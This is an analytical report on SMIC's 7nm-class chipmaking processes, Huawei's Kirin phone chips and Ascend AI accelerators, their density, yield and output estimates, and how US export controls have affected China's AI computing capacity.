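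The Kirin 9030 Pro performs worse than its density suggests. Ahmad and Wagner put it level with Android flagships from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core is 20% faster than Huawei's largest core on integer work and uses 1 W instead of 4.5 W. Apple's core also has a better design and is made on a much newer process, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SMIC's manufacturing.

A comparison with Apple's 2020 M1, made on TSMC's N5, roughly separates the effects of design and process. The M1's large core is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design, and its clock speed is about 16% higher, much of which is probably due to the process. Apple's newer M5 is 2.7 times as fast as Huawei's core, with 60% more work per cycle and a clock speed about 70% higher.

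The effects of design and manufacturing can't be fully separated. A core that does more per cycle needs more transistors, which a denser process can fit in the same area, and clock speed depends on both design and manufacturing. Still, Huawei's core would be unlikely to match the speed of the M1's even if the same design were made on N5.

Changes from the Kirin 9020 are just as hard to attribute to Huawei's design or SMIC's process. The medium core does 17% more integer work per cycle and the small core 14% more, which is an improvement in Huawei's design. On integer work, the small core became 45% more efficient, but the medium core became 7% less efficient. Neither core could hold its rated maximum clock speed in tests, which suggests that heat, power or stability limits them.

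### Evidence on yield

Krishnamurthy expected N+3 to face "significant yield challenges", mainly because of its fine wiring. This is an engineer's judgement based on the chip's structure, not a measured yield.

The only widely quoted yield estimate predates the phone. In the 2025 research note that LaPedus quotes, TD Cowen's Krish Sankar wrote that SMIC's "5.5nm" process was believed to be on a pilot line with yields below 20%. He was presumably describing N+3. For a die the size of the Kirin 9030, that yield would imply at least 1.15 defects per cm² under the random-defect model, about 2.5 to 3.6 times TD Cowen's figures for N+2 that year. At most about 90 of the 450 chips on a wafer would work. Sam Wang's assumption-based model gave yields of 15% to 36% for the same three Huawei chips on a 5nm-class process.

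Huawei put the Kirin 9030 on sale within months, so either the yield rose or Huawei accepted the cost of a low yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) called the 9030 a "production quality smartphone chip" but still forecast low yields on much larger dies. It gave no yield percentage.

Huawei's later phones are weak evidence that supply improved. In October 2026, Huawei used the Kirin 9030 in the standard Mate 90, the cheapest of the range, according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A company very short of working N+3 dies would be less likely to do this. But the plain Kirin 9030 reportedly has fewer active cores than the Pro version, so Huawei may be using partly defective dies.

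### What could follow N+3

Ahmad and Wagner project two further generations, which are not SMIC's own plans. For N+4, SMIC could go back to four M0 wires per cell, which would cut the cell height to 198 nm, and reduce the gate pitch to 54 nm. The density would be 137.8 MTr/mm², level with N5. M2 would have to shrink to about 35 nm and M1 to about 36 nm, so both would probably need quadruple patterning. SMIC could instead relax M1 to one wire per gate, but designers would lose routing flexibility.

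An N+5 process would move power delivery to the back of the wafer and reach a density of about 164 MTr/mm². SMIC would have to learn to thin the wafer, align features on both sides and make electrical contact from the back.

Each step is plausible on its own, but Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to be harder than N+3 and to take longer. N+3 came two years after N+2, so if N+4 takes at least as long, SMIC will match N5's density no earlier than late 2027, seven years after TSMC reached it.

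### Huawei's density figures

Huawei's own figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro is much higher than SemiAnalysis's. Tingbo He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, gives it as 155 MTr/mm². The author leads Huawei's semiconductor business, and the paper includes the formula:

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

An area one gate pitch wide and one cell high has room for two transistors, one n-type and one p-type. Huawei's formula counts two transistors in every such area, while the usual formula counts 1.474 because real cells leave some of those positions empty. With SemiAnalysis's gate pitch of 57 nm and cell height of 228 nm, Huawei's formula gives 154 million transistors per mm². The figures of 113 and 155 therefore describe the same process.

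This agreement is also the best confirmation of the teardown, because Huawei knows the true dimensions and posted the paper in May 2026, before SemiAnalysis published its measurements. The agreement covers only the product of gate pitch and cell height, but that product determines density once the formula is fixed.

Estimates of about 120 MTr/mm² fit neither calculation. By the usual formula, that density would require cells about 215 nm high at the measured gate pitch, but the cells in all three types of CPU core measure 228 nm.

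### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei introduced its next chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in the Mate XT 2 folding phone on 7 September 2026. TechNode (2026) reports that the chip stacks circuits in two layers, and that Huawei claimed higher density without a finer manufacturing process. Huawei calls the method LogicFolding. Copper contacts 1.5 µm apart join two dies face to face, and the designers split individual circuit blocks between the two, so signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one.

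Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan. In the largest CPU core, most of the units that do the calculations are on the upper die, with their caches directly below. The upper die is reportedly made on N+3 and the lower die, which also holds the external connections, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. 凤凰网 traces the same claim about the processes to a social media user's reading of Kurnal's die photographs, which is much weaker evidence than measured pitches.

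Tingbo He gives the new chip's density as 238 MTr/mm², up 55% in one generation. In the Bernstein brokerage note *China Semis*, Lin, Ma and Cui (2026) say this matches TSMC's N3 but warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 238 figure is the number of transistors in both layers divided by the area of one. The average per layer is 119 MTr/mm², less than the Kirin 9030 Pro's 155.

Kurnal's photographs show two dies of about 120.65 mm² each. The new chip therefore covers 14% less area than the Kirin 9030 but contains about 72% more silicon. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that "core die area" fell to 62.5% of the previous generation's. That figure can't refer to the whole die and may describe only the processor cores.

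Huawei's formula gives 280 MTr/mm² for a full layer of N+3 logic over a full layer of N+2 logic. The actual density is lower, at least partly because about 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of that die's usable area.

Stacking raises speed and lowers power use, if Huawei's measurements are right. The largest core's clock speed rises from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. At equal performance, its voltage falls from 1.1 to 0.9 V, according to TechSoda. Switching power varies with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut it by about 33%. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei claims a 41% reduction for that core. Shorter wires could plausibly account for the rest of the reduction. 凤凰网 cites a Bernstein estimate that the chip narrows the gap to Apple's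 phone processors from about four years to three.

Competitors can stack dies too, and the AMD accelerator reaches 460 MTr/mm² this way. Huawei aims for more than 400 MTr/mm² by 2031, which Ahmad and Wagner convert to 295 using the usual formula. They think reaching this target would require a third layer, some use of EUV, or much finer DUV patterning.

The second die also creates a yield problem. TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, who says Huawei bonds whole wafers together. This prevents the factory from pairing good dies with good dies, so the two yields multiply. If half of the N+3 dies and 65% of the N+2 dies worked, only about a third of the stacks would work, even with perfect bonding. Spare circuits could make some of the others usable. Huawei reports a yield close to 100% with spare circuits, but this figure appears to describe the bonding step, not the finished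 chip.

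## What the measurements imply for AI chips and export controls

Analysts measured N+2 and N+3 in phone processors, but US export controls mainly target AI chips. Applying the measurements to Huawei's Ascend accelerators requires knowing which of them SMIC makes.

### Who made the Ascend dies

Huawei's recent accelerators are the 910B, the 910C and the 950. The 910C joins two dies in one package, and the 950 went into mass production in early 2026. Teardowns found TSMC dies in the 910B and 910C, although press reports usually described both as N+2 chips from SMIC.

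TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card and ground down its processor, reportedly a 910B. It found TSMC technology, according to heise online's *Surprise*. TechInsights (2025) completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that October that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TechPowerUp quotes SemiAnalysis as saying that Huawei got around the rules by buying about $500 million of 7nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. SemiAnalysis added that every 910B and 910C chip acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies.

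These samples don't prove that SMIC made no Ascend dies, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) counts dies from both companies. It estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. With one die in each 910B and two in each 910C, those chips would need about 2.0 million dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, only 75% of dies survive packaging, which raises the requirement to about 2.6 million. TSMC's dies alone could have covered both years, so Ascend shipments before 2026 provide almost no evidence about SMIC's production.

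The research group Epoch AI reports that SMIC makes the 950's two dies on N+3, and expects Huawei to use up its stock of TSMC dies in 2026. Epoch AI cites no teardown for the N+3 claim, so the evidence is weaker than for the Kirin 9030.

### From a phone die to an accelerator die

TD Cowen put SMIC's 7nm yield at 60–70% in 2025. If the middle of that range, 65%, applies to the 137 mm² Kirin 9020, the random-defect model gives about 0.31 defects per cm². The same defect density can then be applied to a larger die:

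accelerator yield = phone yield ^ (accelerator die area / phone die area)

Epoch AI puts the area of each 910C die at about 665 mm², almost five times that of the phone chip. The 910C die's yield would be only 12%.

| Die | Area | If the phone die yields 60% | 65% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Ascend 950, each die | 400 mm² | 23% | 28% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each die | 665 mm² | 8% | 12% | 18% |

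The 950 row assumes that N+3 has as few defects as N+2, which is probably optimistic. The 910C row depends heavily on the assumed die area. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* used 456 mm², the size of the original Ascend 910's main die, as a guide to the 910B. At that size, the yield would be 24%.

Reported Ascend yields are higher than 12%. In 2024 the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz put the 910B's yield at 20%. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield close to 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, double that of a year earlier. This figure came from two unnamed people, according to the quotation in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) says the improvement made the Ascend production line profitable for the first time. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly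 hits 40% yield, turns profitable* adds that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

Part of the difference could arise because the random-defect model counts only flawless dies. An accelerator consists largely of identical cores, so Huawei can switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. Tom's Hardware noted that translations of the Korean report disagreed on whether four in five 910Bs were unusable or merely had defects. It considered the latter more likely, because a true yield of 20% would make production uneconomic.

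By a rough calculation, a 665 mm² die has 2.1 fatal defects on average at 0.31 defects per cm². Assume that cores Huawei can switch off make up 60% of its area, which is not an extreme figure. If Huawei can sell dies with one defect in a core, the yield rises from 12% to 28%. If it can also sell dies with two such defects, the yield is 38%, close to the Financial Times figure.

Clustering also helps, because several defects on one die ruin only that die. A standard extension of the model is:

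yield = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A is the die area, D is the defect density and a lower α means the defects cluster more strongly. If the phone die still yields 65%, the 910C die yields 21% with α = 2 and 28% with α = 1, before any cores are switched off.

A 40% yield for Ascend dies is compatible with a 65% yield for phone chips but does not confirm it, because salvage and clustering can explain a wide range of results. The 40% may not even be SMIC's yield. The Financial Times' sources said the 910C was made on N+2, but the samples TechInsights later opened contained TSMC dies.

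Sam Wang's modelled yields for three Huawei chips on a 7nm-class process raise a similar problem. They range from 25% to 46% for a phone processor, a medium accelerator and a large one. If the phone processor has the 46% yield and the Kirin 9020's area, the random-defect model gives a yield of only about 2% for a 665 mm² die, or 15% if defects are strongly clustered (α = 1). Wang must therefore have assumed a smaller accelerator, some salvage of partly defective dies, or losses that do not grow with die area. LaPedus mentions only "certain assumptions", so the figures are hard to use as a check on the others.

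The 950's design is indirect evidence that yield mattered to Huawei. Epoch AI thinks Huawei reduced the die size from 665 to 400 mm² because it expected to depend more on SMIC. At 0.31 defects per cm², a wafer gives about 10 flawless 665 mm² dies, enough for five 910Cs, or about 41 flawless 400 mm² dies, enough for twenty 950s.

N+3 must also have improved since 2025, when TD Cowen reported pilot-line yields below 20%. If that figure applied to a phone-sized die, only about 1% of 400 mm² dies would be flawless. Huawei could not mass-produce the 950 at that yield without salvaging most of the dies.

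### Memory is the tighter limit on output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Its 2025 estimate is almost the same as that of Patel and colleagues, who rejected the much lower figure of 200,000 that a US export-control official gave Congress. If the official was counting only what China could make without TSMC's dies, that figure conflicts less with theirs than it appears to.

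An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data quickly, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. China produced little HBM, so its companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Patel and colleagues calculated that this was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to produce only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 more in 2026.

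Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows how Huawei could exceed that:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM, which makes their memory slower. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The lower speed is less of a problem when an AI model reads a prompt than when it generates an answer. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI inferred them from unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors.

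Designing a major product around slower memory is strong evidence that HBM was scarce. Patel and colleagues also note that Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but not to restore access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

Estimates of wafer capacity disagree, so wafers could still become a limit. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7nm-class and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and call this conservative. Nikkei's figure for all of China in early 2026 was below 20,000. Patel and colleagues also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could supply millions of Ascend dies a month. This is impossible for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm², including defective ones.

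The 950 is less demanding. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million units requires 2.14 million dies. If N+3 has the same defect density as N+2 and a quarter of the packages fail, SMIC would need about 5,800 wafers a month. Even the lowest capacity estimate is enough for that, but phone chips use the same capacity, and the estimates do not separate N+3 from N+2.

Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up when it brought forward the next Ascend (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also shelved a global AI chip rollout because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

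### Comparing Huawei with Nvidia

Huawei trails Nvidia by more in total computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, about four times Huawei's number. In computing power, Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. These figures are based on the chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice.

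Transistor density explains only a small part of the performance gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 has 6.75 times the 950's peak performance on low-precision arithmetic. It has roughly twice the silicon area, and its process, from TSMC's N5 family, is about a fifth denser than SMIC's N+3. Area and density together account for a factor of about 2.4. The remaining factor of 2.8 must come from design, clock speed and power. But the process also affects the area, since Huawei probably chose small dies to protect its yield.

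Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the 910Cs and delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Each system uses 768 large dies, so the supply of working dies and memory becomes more important.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how much power the computers at Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could use, based on the cooling equipment they identified on each building in satellite images. Moving fans and water vapour suggested which buildings were operating. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales at the time.

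The Horinger data centre runs an estimated 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. It is among the largest AI data centres in China, but has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Horinger's 910Cs resemble the samples TechInsights opened, much of the site runs on silicon made in Taiwan.

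One building still under construction in August 2026 is due to use the 950. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the building will open in early 2028 and help bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Memory may limit Huawei less by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 to 9 times. The performance of each chip, and therefore SMIC's process, would then account for more of Huawei's gap with Nvidia.

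### What the rules block

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and the Netherlands has withheld permission to export them to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced processors. From September 2023 the Netherlands also required licences to export ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water to produce finer lines.

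The Mate 60 appeared just as those Dutch rules took effect. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights called its chip a "great geopolitical challenge" to the countries restricting China and predicted tighter controls. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence SMIC could make 7nm chips at scale. Her statement was consistent with the teardown, because nobody can tell from one phone how many working chips a factory makes. The US tightened its rules on AI chips and equipment that October, although it had been preparing the update since before the phone came out.

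The controls have left gaps. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some SMIC sites could still buy ASML's older NXT:1980 machines, which can make 7nm-class chips. On 2 December 2024 the US announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, more than half of the stockpile.

Washington has also restricted software for designing advanced chips since 2022. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei nevertheless released several processors made on N+2 and N+3 without the Western design tools.

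The main proposal in 2026 is the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that concerns DUV. It would require allies to adopt US controls on chipmaking equipment or face US controls on their own tools. It would also end repairs, software updates and training for machines already in Chinese factories, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026). *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to comply. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, and *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) suggests that it may not pass this year.

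The teardowns help explain why servicing chipmaking machines matters. N+3 needs more patterning steps than N+2, and the more steps each wafer requires, the more an ageing or badly aligned machine reduces SMIC's output and yield. However, cross-sections cannot be used to identify which machines SMIC used or how well they are running.

### Did the controls work?

Those who think the controls failed can point to SMIC's steady progress. By late 2025 the company had brought three generations of 7nm-class process to market, apparently without EUV, and Huawei had used the last two in flagship phones. The measured dimensions support this part of the argument well.

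SMIC's reported licensing of N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong may be more important. Ahmad and Wagner argue that sanctions on SMIC alone become less effective once other factories know how to make the same chips, and they name Alibaba's chip division and the AI chip designer Cambricon as possible beneficiaries. They give no licence terms or documents. A teardown of a Hua Hong chip could test the licensing claim, since a licensed process should have almost the same pitches, cell height and contact layout as SMIC's.

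Huawei's sales are weaker evidence that export controls have failed. Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But US rules limit what Nvidia can sell there, so Huawei could lead the market even if China remained short of computing power.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Zhang (2026) reports his argument in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the state-run Global Times. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, so it has a strong interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make the prediction wrong. Patel and colleagues counter that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls and would continue without them.

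CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, however, argues that the controls are meant to limit AI computing power, so they shouldn't be judged by whether SMIC develops a new process. By that standard, Epoch AI's estimate of less than 4% of Nvidia's output is the strongest evidence that the controls worked. Epoch AI concludes that they made competing "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei but didn't stop it.

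The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* overstates this case by claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 figure for Huawei would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is expected to sell this year. The paper's claim must be based on a much lower estimate of Huawei's production.

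The teardowns support the claim that progress has been slow. Five years after Huawei's last TSMC-made flagship phone chip, its best phone chip still used a less dense process, and losing access to TSMC is the obvious explanation. The extra patterning also supports the claim that SMIC's route is more complicated, but the teardowns don't measure how much it adds to the cost. The claim that volumes are small is based entirely on estimates of wafers, memory and sales.

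The TSMC dies in the Ascends are evidence for both sides of the debate over export controls. Huawei went to considerable trouble to obtain them, which suggests that SMIC could not supply enough good dies in time. But Huawei still received millions of dies through purchases the controls were supposed to prevent.
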